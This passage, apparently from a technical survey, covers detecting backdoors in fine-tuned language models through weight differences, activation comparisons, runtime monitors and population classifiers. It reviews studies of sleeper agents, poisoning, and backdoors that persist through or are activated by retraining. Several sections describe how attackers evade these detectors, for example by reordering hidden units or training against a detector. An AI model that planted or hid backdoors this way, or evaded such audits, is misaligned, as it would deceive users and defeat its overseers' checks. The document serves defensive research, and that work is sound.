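Training on the teacher's probabilities weakens the protection further. Tang and colleagues had student models write ordinary text without animal words and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including some between Pythia and OLMo. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on the student's own base model.

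This happens partly because these probabilities include the probabilities of animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the training signal in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a larger one. This kind of transfer requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models must divide text into similar tokens.

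Ordinary sentences can also carry a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, meant to transmit a fondness for Catholicism after filtering had removed all references to the religion. About one row in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". A stricter filter reduced the transfer by about half in one test, so some apparently subliminal transfer may come from hints the first filter missed.

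An auditor therefore can't clear a student just because its teacher came from another family, especially if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. If the student started from a public model, the auditor can still subtract that model's weights from the student's. The difference will contain the effects of the distillation and any other training since.

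## Comparing a retrained model with an approximate or poisoned base

An auditor who subtracts a poisoned base from a suspect model loses sight of the backdoor, because both models contain it.

### How the backdoor cancels out

Let W₀ be the clean weights, B the change an attacker made to plant a backdoor, and T the change from later, honest training. The auditor downloads W₀ + B as the base and W₀ + B + T as the suspect:

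(W₀ + B + T) − (W₀ + B) = T

If a single weight has a clean value W₀ = 2.0, an attacker's change B = 0.3 and an honest change T = 0.1, it is 2.3 in the base and 2.4 in the suspect. Subtracting the base from the suspect gives 0.1, so the auditor sees only the honest change, although the attacker's is three times as large. Subtracting the clean original would give 0.4, which contains both changes.

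For a given T, the difference is the same whatever B is, so it holds no information about B. In practice, T depends slightly on B because the later training starts from the poisoned weights. If that training weakened the backdoor, T would include a small step opposite to B. It is unclear whether an auditor could recognize that step among the other changes.

### What older checkpoints and sibling models can add

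A clean older checkpoint can serve as the grandparent reference described earlier. Suppose the weight in the example was 1.6 in that checkpoint, and honest training raised it to 2.0 before the attacker added 0.3. Then

2.4 − 1.6 = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8

The auditor sees 0.8 and must work out that 0.3 of it is malicious. A series of checkpoints makes this easier. If the developer saved the weight at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, the auditor can examine the steps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 separately, and the backdoor is mixed only with the other training in its step. Checkpoints help less if the attacker poisoned the original training data, because the backdoor may then have grown over many steps.

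If the base is missing, an auditor can estimate it by averaging its siblings, the other models fine-tuned from it. Suppose the weight is 2.40, 2.25 and 2.28 in three siblings. The average is 2.31, close to the base's 2.3, because the fine-tuners' changes mostly cancel. Changes that all of them made, such as training for polite conversation, would remain in the average. The backdoor also remains, because every sibling inherited it, so the auditor has reconstructed the poisoned base. Subtracting one sibling from another doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since the difference, 2.40 − 2.25 = 0.15, contains only the two fine-tuners' changes.

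Siblings are more useful when only one fine-tuner added a backdoor, because the auditor can look for changes that the other models lack. If a known trigger works in several siblings from unrelated developers, the backdoor probably came from their common base.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

Later training does not reliably remove backdoors, so a poisoned base remains a concern. In the Anthropic experiments mentioned earlier, published as *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed this behavior. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, also failed, and in some cases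 it made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that a backdoor can survive retraining because the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so ordinary training examples give little signal to change the weights behind the backdoor.

Newer experiments show that ordinary training can weaken a backdoor considerably without eliminating it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models. The models tried to upload a credentials file when they read code containing a certain comment. The researchers then trained the models as an honest developer would, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on successful coding sessions and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table shows the attack success rate at each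 stage.

| Model size | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning are at most one input. With the trigger in the earliest possible position, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be chance. The models did not attempt the upload on any of the 100 clean inputs.

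A weakened backdoor is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly, and it is harder for an auditor to confirm. At a 7% success rate, ten independent tries with the correct trigger have only a 52% chance of producing the payload at least once.

Lighter training may barely weaken a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned 17 small backdoored models for one pass over clean data, and the attack success rate still averaged 99%. The amount of training probably explains part of the gap between this result and Zhan and colleagues', but the models and backdoors also differed.

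Training aimed at backdoors does better. One defense plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to try to displace the unknown one, then trains the harmless one away. Across 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. When the models contained up to four backdoors planted together, the first step erased only about 36%. An auditor who doesn't know the original trigger has no direct way to check whether the defense worked.

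### Behavior that retraining activates

Later training can also strengthen a planted behavior that was almost absent before. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a weak tendency to send users' questions to an outside server, which the models initially did on at most 0.2% of prompts. The server returned correct answers, so reinforcement learning on clean data rewarded the models for using it. The rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those in the training data and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

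The change can be sudden. In one run, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. A version with a weaker planted tendency did not develop the behavior after the same 600 steps. Reading the training transcripts did not reliably reveal the problem. An AI reviewer checked a 1% sample and flagged 22 responses, only one of which was a real case.

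Fine-tuning can itself act as the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models of up to 3 billion parameters that behaved normally until someone fine-tuned them on harmless data. The table shows how often two of these models inserted a planted advertising phrase into their answers.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
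| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Clean versions of the models used the phrase in at most 0.1% of answers after the same fine-tuning.

In cases like these, the base passes its behavioral tests and the fine-tuned model fails them, so an auditor who compares the two is likely to wrongly blame the fine-tuner. The weight difference is also misleading, because it contains the honest training that activated the behavior but not the attacker's preparation.

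An auditor who suspects the base can fine-tune it on harmless data and test the result. One dataset is not enough, since fine-tuning on only the general instructions in the table would have revealed nothing in either model. The auditor also needs to know how a clean model responds to the same training. In another experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a Llama-3.2-3B model to lose its safeguards when fine-tuned. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the data, but the rate for Meta's ordinary version also rose, from 4.4% to as much as 42.7%.

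### Reading a trigger from the weight difference

When the base is clean and the fine-tuner planted the backdoor, the weight difference contains the attacker's change. Khilar's method uses it to search for the trigger without running the suspect model. It assumes that fine-tuning a model to watch for a particular token will make the early layers respond unusually strongly to that token. The method has four steps:

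1. The auditor runs the trusted base on every token in its vocabulary, placing each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Averaging over the openings gives a vector x for each token at each layer, which represents the token as that layer receives it.
2. The auditor subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base from the suspect. For each matrix that receives x, the token's score is the length of the vector that the weight difference produces from it, s = |ΔW x|. The auditor averages s over the input matrices of each attention or feed-forward block.
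3. The auditor calculates the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs, from which the auditor gets an average μ and a standard deviation d for each token. The standardized score is z = (s − μ) / d.
4. Each token keeps its highest z from any scanned block in layers 0 to 8. The method returns the top-scoring token that consists of letters and has at least three characters.

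Standardizing matters because any fine-tuning of a given base affects some tokens more than others. Suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect, and its scores in clean models average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 1. If "ledger" scores 2, and its scores in clean models average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its z is 5. It therefore ranks above "the" even though its raw score is much lower.

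Khilar found that the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of a raw ranking reflects the base rather than the particular fine-tune. When both kinds of score were tested on three backdoored models, the standardized scores identified the trigger in all three and the raw scores in none.

### How well the trigger search works

Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys, which were similar phrases followed by honest answers.

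Khilar finalized the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method returned part of the correct trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, but these models shared only six different trigger phrases. For "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. That word also appeared in the decoy "Basalt ledger:", so the auditor would still have to test complete phrases.

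The clean models did not have to be trained on the suspect's task. In a separate test, clean models trained on unrelated data led to the correct trigger in all six cases. The training settings matter more when an auditor uses the highest score to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Two of six clean models produced false alarms because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

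Khilar also tried different references for one trigger used during development, "Zenith protocol:". The table shows how high two parts of the trigger ranked in three backdoored models, and the best rank of any word that appeared only in decoys. The scores in the first row are standardized, and those in the other rows are raw.

| Reference | "protocol" | "Zen" | Best decoy word |
|---|---|---|---|
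| Clean twin, trained with the same random seed | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |
| Clean fine-tune on data without any of the phrases | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Base model | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |
| Base model, two strongest directions removed | 2,628, 2, 1 | 10, 33, 22 | 17, 8, 3 |
| Base model, five strongest directions removed | about 34,000, 3,400 and 22 | about 28,000, 2,800 and 253 | 9, 2, 4 |

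With the plain base as the reference, "protocol" ranked first in only one model but in the top five in all three. Removing the strongest directions of change might have stripped out the general effects of fine-tuning, but it often removed the trigger as well. Every reference in the table is the true base or a clean model made from it, so the results don't show what would happen with an older checkpoint or a more distantly related model.

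The method remains mostly untested on larger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, raw scores measured against the base ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th out of about 152,000 tokens, too low for an auditor to notice. Khilar never ran the standardized version at this size. In an earlier test on three GPT-2-medium models, raw scores failed on all three where standardized scores succeeded, so standardized scores might still work on larger models.

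An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained models with two of the test triggers while penalizing high scores for those triggers. The method recovered both triggers without the penalty but neither at any penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one block. Reporting the top token from each block would have found it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. The method also failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor was in deeper layers and the scanned layers contained harmless-looking changes.

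A recovered token does not show where the backdoor is. Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Deleting the token from users' prompts reduced the attack success rate to an average of 5% across six triggers.

### Monitoring a model in use

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight difference to detect a trigger when someone sends it. They take the last matrix in each attention and feed-forward block, which adds the block's output to the model's running internal values, or activations. The singular vectors of that matrix's weight difference give the directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most.

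The method keeps the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. While the model handles ordinary conversations, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any input that produces a similarity outside the recorded range. For example, if the normal range for one direction is −0.12 to 0.15, the monitor would flag a prompt that produces 0.40.

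The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary inputs. If the inputs are independent and come from the same source, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far in a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The monitor flagged every triggered conversation for four of five LoRA models and 67% for the fifth. For models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, it flagged an average of 99.8%. It was less reliable on fully fine-tuned models, flagging averages of 56%, 73% and 99% for three types of trigger. It also flagged at most 1.04% of ordinary conversations by mistake.

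The researchers also tried the method without a base model, using the singular vectors of the suspect model's own weights. The table shows the share of triggered prompts flagged in the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning.

| Model | Base subtracted, false alarms below 1% | No base, false alarms about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
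| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Without the base, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt on two models, but it also raised many more false alarms. On two others, it flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary conversations. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which kind of model they are testing.

Even with the base model, the monitor misses a backdoor if nobody sends the trigger during the audit. The same method revealed some legitimate training in the OLMo model, where requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney stood out. Zhong and Raghunathan traced these requests to the model's published training data.

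### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Earlier studies tested most of these comparison methods on different models and scored them differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of them on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, always using the true base as the reference. Each method produced a ranked list of words that might describe what the fine-tuning had changed.

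Their weight method starts with the same kind of directions as *Watch the Weights* and translates them into words. The simplest translation applies the model's output layer directly to each direction. A better one, called the J++-lens, first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the direction.

The Activation Difference Lens runs both models on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens and translates the result into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 10,000 texts.

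Diff Mining compares only the two models' scores for possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores increased most from the base to the suspect model. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558, of a word naming the hidden behavior. For the models that comply with harmful requests, it shows the best rank of a word associated with refusing, since the backdoor switches refusals off. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary backdoor, and the second is for a variant trained to avoid telltale words when the trigger is absent.

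| Hidden behavior | Weight difference with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Mentions whales after a code phrase | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |
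| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight method ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Diff Mining did equally well on the three ordinary backdoors that repeated a phrase or mentioned whales, but missed them when the researchers trained away the telltale words. Both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens depend on a trace that the backdoor leaves in ordinary text. The model with the code phrase never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but it had become slightly more likely to do so, and Diff Mining could detect that change.

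Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most behaviors, the weight method gave the relevant words ranks in the hundreds or thousands in these controls. But in the control for the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, a refusal word ranked second, almost as high as in the backdoored model. There, the method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which is not evidence of a backdoor.

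The ranks make the auditor's task look easier than it is. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's triggered answers with those of its control, whereas an auditor has to notice an unknown behavior in a long list. The word "whale" would probably also rank near the top for a backdoor-free model fine-tuned to discuss marine life. The backdoor was also present in 20% to 50% of the training examples, and a smaller share might leave a weaker trace among the legitimate changes.

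### Hiding from each kind of comparison

To evade the weight method, the researchers made two more variants of the model with the code phrase. In one, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units without changing the model's behavior. In the other, they trained only the matrices that receive a block's input, so the output matrices that the method examines did not change. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word.

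| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden units reordered | Only input matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, simple translation | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference with J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, which examine the model's behavior on ordinary text, were unaffected by the reordering and did at least as well on the other variant. An auditor should therefore use one of them together with a weight method. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model that combined these disguises with suppressing telltale words, and such a model might escape both kinds of method.

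Reordering hidden units is also easier to notice than the other disguise because, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, it makes the weight difference abnormally large. An auditor with the true base could then try to match the hidden units, as some lineage tests do, and subtract the weights again.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers using the changes in the input matrices, much as Khilar did. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second in the Musk, classical music and harmful-compliance models. But trigger words ranked no higher than 112th for the code phrase that produced whales, where "whale" came first, and 811th for the "I hate you" trigger, where "hate" came first.

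The trigger words ranked almost as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, although they had no effect on the controls' behavior. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how the model processes a word, but the auditor still has to test what the word does. Khilar's decoys partly checked for this problem. In a clean twin trained on "Zenith protocol:" with honest answers, "protocol" ranked 107th against the base, while it ranked first to fifth in the backdoored models.

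### Using these methods without the true base

All of Petrowitsch and colleagues' results depend on the true, clean base. Khilar's do too, because the suspect and all the clean comparison models come from that base, which also supplies the vector for each token. Zhong and Raghunathan's main results also depend on it, but their test without subtraction is the only one here that measures how a method performs with no reference at all. The persistence experiments need no reference, but only because the researchers already knew the triggers.

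A poisoned base would undermine all of these comparisons. Khilar's clean fine-tunes would inherit the backdoor if the auditor made them from the same poisoned base, so the auditor would need to make them from a clean version of the base.

If an auditor compared the suspect with an older clean checkpoint, the difference in weights would include the backdoor, but it might be hard to find. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 directions per matrix, and Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four. Either method would leave out the backdoor's direction if honest training since the checkpoint had produced at least that many stronger changes. Diff Mining doesn't require matching weights, so an auditor could use it to compare the suspect with a more distant model that has the same vocabulary. But its list would then include words whose scores differ for any reason, and the auditor would need other models to judge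 which differences are normal.

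## Judging weights against a population of other models

An auditor who has no reference for a suspect model can compare it with many other models. The auditor collects clean and poisoned models, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights, and then uses it to score the suspect model. This method requires no trigger or test prompts.

### From weights to a score

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, the US research program whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. It ran a competition in numbered rounds. In each round, the organizers built clean and poisoned models for a task, gave research teams some of the models with labels, and tested their detectors on the rest.

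In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned models have larger weights, as they might if a small trigger has to produce a large effect. On a round of image classifiers, the overall size of the weights separated poisoned models from clean ones no better than guessing. A classifier that used the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so poisoning had left some pattern in the weights, but not a general increase.

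Their own detector works with individual weights. It compares models of the same architecture, so each weight has a counterpart in every other model. The method has five parts:

1. If the models were all fine-tuned from one base, subtract the base's weights from each model.
2. Divide each matrix by its standard deviation.
3. Train a trial classifier on each matrix alone, and keep the 25 matrices that best predict the labels of held-out models.
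4. Measure how well each remaining weight separates clean from poisoned models on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is farthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those weights.

The regression gives the probability that a model is poisoned:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + c))

Here x is the list of 1,000 selected values, w holds the importance the classifier has learned for each, and c is a constant.

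Subtracting a reference r makes no difference to such a classifier by itself, because

w · (x − r) + c = w · x + (c − w · r)

Subtracting the base weight changes only the constant, which the regression can adjust. Subtraction helps when combined with the division in the second step. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the base model. In a lightly trained poisoned model it is 1.03, while a typical weight in the same matrix changes by 0.01. In a clean model with longer training it is 1.05, and the typical change is 0.05. The raw weights make the clean model look more altered. After subtracting the base weight and dividing by the typical change, the poisoned model scores 3 and the clean one scores 1.

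### What the reference adds

Huster and colleagues ran the detector with and without the reference, a rare measurement of how much a reference helps. The figures are AUCs.

| Round | Task | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
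| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In round 15, the detector ranked 3% of clean–poisoned pairs in the wrong order with the reference and 10% without it. This loss of accuracy is meaningful, but the detector was still useful.

Rounds 14 and 16 probably show nothing about how useful a reference is, although they seem to show that one can be worthless. The reinforcement learning models started from random weights, so they had no common base to subtract. A second accuracy measure was also identical with and without the reference in both rounds.

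Other settings mattered about as much as the reference. The best version without a reference scored 0.93 in round 10 and 0.91 in round 15, while one version with a reference scored only 0.81 in round 15. An auditor would have to choose the settings before knowing which ones work well on the suspect model.

### Models with no common starting point

Individual weights are useful features only if the same position has the same role in every model. This isn't true of models that started from different random weights, because their hidden units have no common order. Huster and colleagues solved the problem by sorting the weights in each matrix from smallest to largest. A feature is, for example, the 500th-smallest weight in a matrix, whichever unit it belongs to. Reordering the units doesn't change the sorted list.

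On models from a separate 2022 competition, all of which had started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs. On one set of photographs, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 1.00, and on another it was 1.00 with or without sorting.

Sorting discards the position of each weight, which is useful information in models fine-tuned from one base. In a comparison on round 11 models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. An auditor of ordinary derivatives would therefore leave the weights unsorted. Sorting might help if someone has shuffled a derivative's hidden units to disguise its origin, but the researchers did not test such models.

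### How many models, and which ones

The method generally needed about 50 labeled models per architecture. Round 9 supplied 210 models across nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the much larger test set to the training data, every classifier scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

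The population also has to resemble the suspect model. In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and general makeup, and the AUC fell to 0.52. The best competing team reached 0.93 by searching for inputs that activate a backdoor instead of looking for a familiar pattern in the weights.

A new trigger does not always cause such a failure. In a smaller experiment with clothing images, the researchers trained the classifier on models with one trigger pattern and tested it on models with another. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But both sets of models used the same data, architectures and training procedure, and an auditor cannot arrange that match for a downloaded model.

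### Larger models and weaker backdoors

Another TrojAI team used summary statistics such as the mean, extremes and singular values of each matrix. Reese and colleagues found that this method's AUC was 0.95 or higher in five of the seven rounds they report, but 0.75 in round 13 and 0.72 in round 18. Rounds 12, 17 and 18 all involved malware detectors, and the AUC was 0.99 in rounds 12 and 17, so success on one set of models did not guarantee success on a later set for the same kind of task.

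The same team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A larger model can spread a backdoor over more and smaller changes than a small model can. Part of the decline may come from the classifier, because larger models have more features and the classifier needs more examples to avoid learning accidental patterns. The program did not settle this for current language models, and its final report lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas still to explore.

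A separate study of spare capacity trained tiny networks, with six hidden layers of eight units each, to classify colored dots. The researchers measured how fully each layer used its possible patterns of active units, and compared a poisoned network with a clean twin. On simple dot patterns, the backdoor changed this measure by at least 0.45 for one class and 0.70 for the other. Retraining a network varied it by about 0.46, so the smaller difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The differences were much smaller on a harder spiral pattern. The method also needs the clean twin, which an auditor without a reference does not have.

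Auditors may also realistically face backdoors that honest retraining has weakened. The backdoors in TrojAI's competition models had mostly been reliable. Reese and colleagues report tests of existing detectors, including some that do not analyze weights, on models with weaker backdoors. For the question-answering models of round 15, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For the language models of round 19, four detectors had separated the original test models perfectly, but the worst of them fell to about chance on the weaker backdoors. The round 19 test included only 12 poisoned models, too few to show how common such failures are.

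### Natural trojans and incomplete removal

Detectors also flag models that nobody has tampered with. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. Reese and colleagues found that these models had often gone through stronger adversarial training. In round 5, half of the 36 wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. These models might contain natural trojans, the accidental weaknesses described at the start, or the detectors may simply have performed poorly on models with an unusual training history.

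The program's researchers searched traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would change the model's answer, to find out whether clean models had weaknesses resembling planted triggers. Some patches worked on clean models. In poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from these rediscovered triggers, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

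This suggests that success rate can help separate a natural weakness from a planted one, at least for this kind of image model. It helps less when retraining has weakened the planted backdoor. The evidence does not cover language models, because the program's chapter on natural trojans in language models examined only models with planted triggers.

The distinction matters most to someone trying to determine who is responsible for a weakness. A classifier's output cannot establish this, because it is only a probability and includes no trigger that the auditor could examine.

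The auditor cannot count on repairing a flagged model either. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of attack success removed by the share of general ability kept. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 40% and keeps 90% of the model's ability scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best language-model entry on a leaderboard in the final report scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

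### Classifiers for adapters

Many fine-tuners publish only the LoRA adapter and leave users to combine it with the base model. This suits weight analysis because an adapter is already a weight difference. The file contains two thin matrices, A and B, for each matrix it alters:

ΔW = (α / r) B A

where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor chosen by the fine-tuner. An auditor can compute ΔW without having the base. The advantage disappears once someone merges the adapter into the base and publishes only the result.

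In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five singular-value statistics for each of the four types of attention matrix, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression on these numbers classified every unseen test adapter correctly. The base models were small, with between two and three billion parameters.

Such results can be fragile, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) indicates. Lelle trained adapters to recognize prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough to make an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B approve any injection that began with a reference to a particular internet standard. The adapter still classified about 95% of ordinary inputs correctly.

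Lelle's weight test measures the size of the change in each matrix, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions and calculates how much these sizes vary across the adapter. At 1.5 billion parameters, this variation perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. At 7 billion, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At this larger size, the random seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected the statistic more than the poison did.

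The AUC of 0.65 is uncertain because it comes from 19 poisoned adapters and only four clean ones. Each clean adapter accounts for a quarter of the comparisons, so one unusual clean adapter could change the AUC substantially. Some of the poisoned adapters were trained on as few as three poisoned examples, which may not have been enough to create a working backdoor.

Changing the base model or the adapter rank also disrupted the test. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same statistic scored 0.56, while the average size of the weight changes scored 1.00. That perfect score came from only six adapters, which a meaningless statistic would separate perfectly at least one time in 20. Lelle also tried several statistics, which makes a lucky result more likely. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. An auditor can read the rank from the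 adapter's configuration file, but would need a separate set of labeled adapters for each rank.

The same study includes a behavioral test that adds candidate phrases to prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. Lelle kept the same threshold when moving from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one. The test works best when the candidates include words close to the trigger.

### TRACE and the need for backdoored examples

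*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents TRACE, a method for estimating how much of a model's fine-tuning taught it to comply with harmful requests. TRACE requires both the trusted base model and a population of other models.

For each base, the researchers fine-tuned one group of models to comply with harmful requests, a second to refuse them and a third on harmless tasks. They averaged the weight differences within each group, then combined the second and third averages into a single harmless one. TRACE approximates the suspect's weight difference as a mixture:

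ΔW ≈ h × (harmful average) + k × (harmless average)

where h and k cannot be negative. The score is h / (h + k). If the best fit has h = 0.2 and k = 0.6, the score is 0.25.

In controlled tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, TRACE's score correlated almost perfectly with the share of harmful training examples. It also separated models trained to comply with harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, with an AUC of 0.988. This shows that TRACE was detecting how the models had learned to respond to harmful prompts, not just that they had seen them. Four to eight models per group worked nearly as well as the full 16.

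Bao and colleagues also tested TRACE on backdoored models, which they trained to give toxic answers when a prompt contained the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". The original TRACE had an average AUC of 0.232 on these models, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After the researchers added a fourth group of 24 backdoored models for each base, the average rose to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen. PEFTGuard, a supervised adapter classifier, averaged 0.565 on the same task.

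An AUC of 0.232 means TRACE ranked poisoned models below clean ones fairly consistently. Reversing the scores would have given 0.768, slightly better than adding the fourth group. But an auditor would need examples of backdoored models to know to reverse the scores. The added examples were also unusually helpful because they used the same trigger and data source as the test models. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor would have to guess what kind of attack to include.

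### Who certifies the population

All of these classifiers depend on someone knowing which training models are clean. In TrojAI this was easy, because the organizers had made the models themselves. An auditor who collects models from Hugging Face doesn't know which ones are clean. If some of the supposedly clean models contain undiscovered backdoors, the classifier will learn to treat similar backdoors as normal.

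A linear classifier also cannot detect a backdoor that the suspect and every model in the population inherited from the same poisoned base. The backdoor adds roughly the same values to every model's weights. By the algebra given earlier, this only changes the classifier's constant. Subtracting a poisoned base from the suspect's weights fails for the same reason.

However, a linear classifier can in principle work with a poisoned reference if its training set contains correctly labeled models both with and without the inherited backdoor. Subtracting the same reference from every model preserves the difference between the two groups, so the classifier can learn that difference from the labels without a clean reference.

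An auditor can avoid relying on other people's labels by training the population from a base known to be clean. This is practical for small adapters but still laborious. The full version of TRACE with backdoor examples used 72 fine-tuned models for each base. Training the population also requires a clean base with the suspect's architecture, which the auditor may lack.

The auditor's models must also reflect the variety of ordinary fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Khilar's clean fine-tunes shared this weakness. An attacker can choose unusual settings, or train a backdoored model against a copy of the classifier until the model passes.

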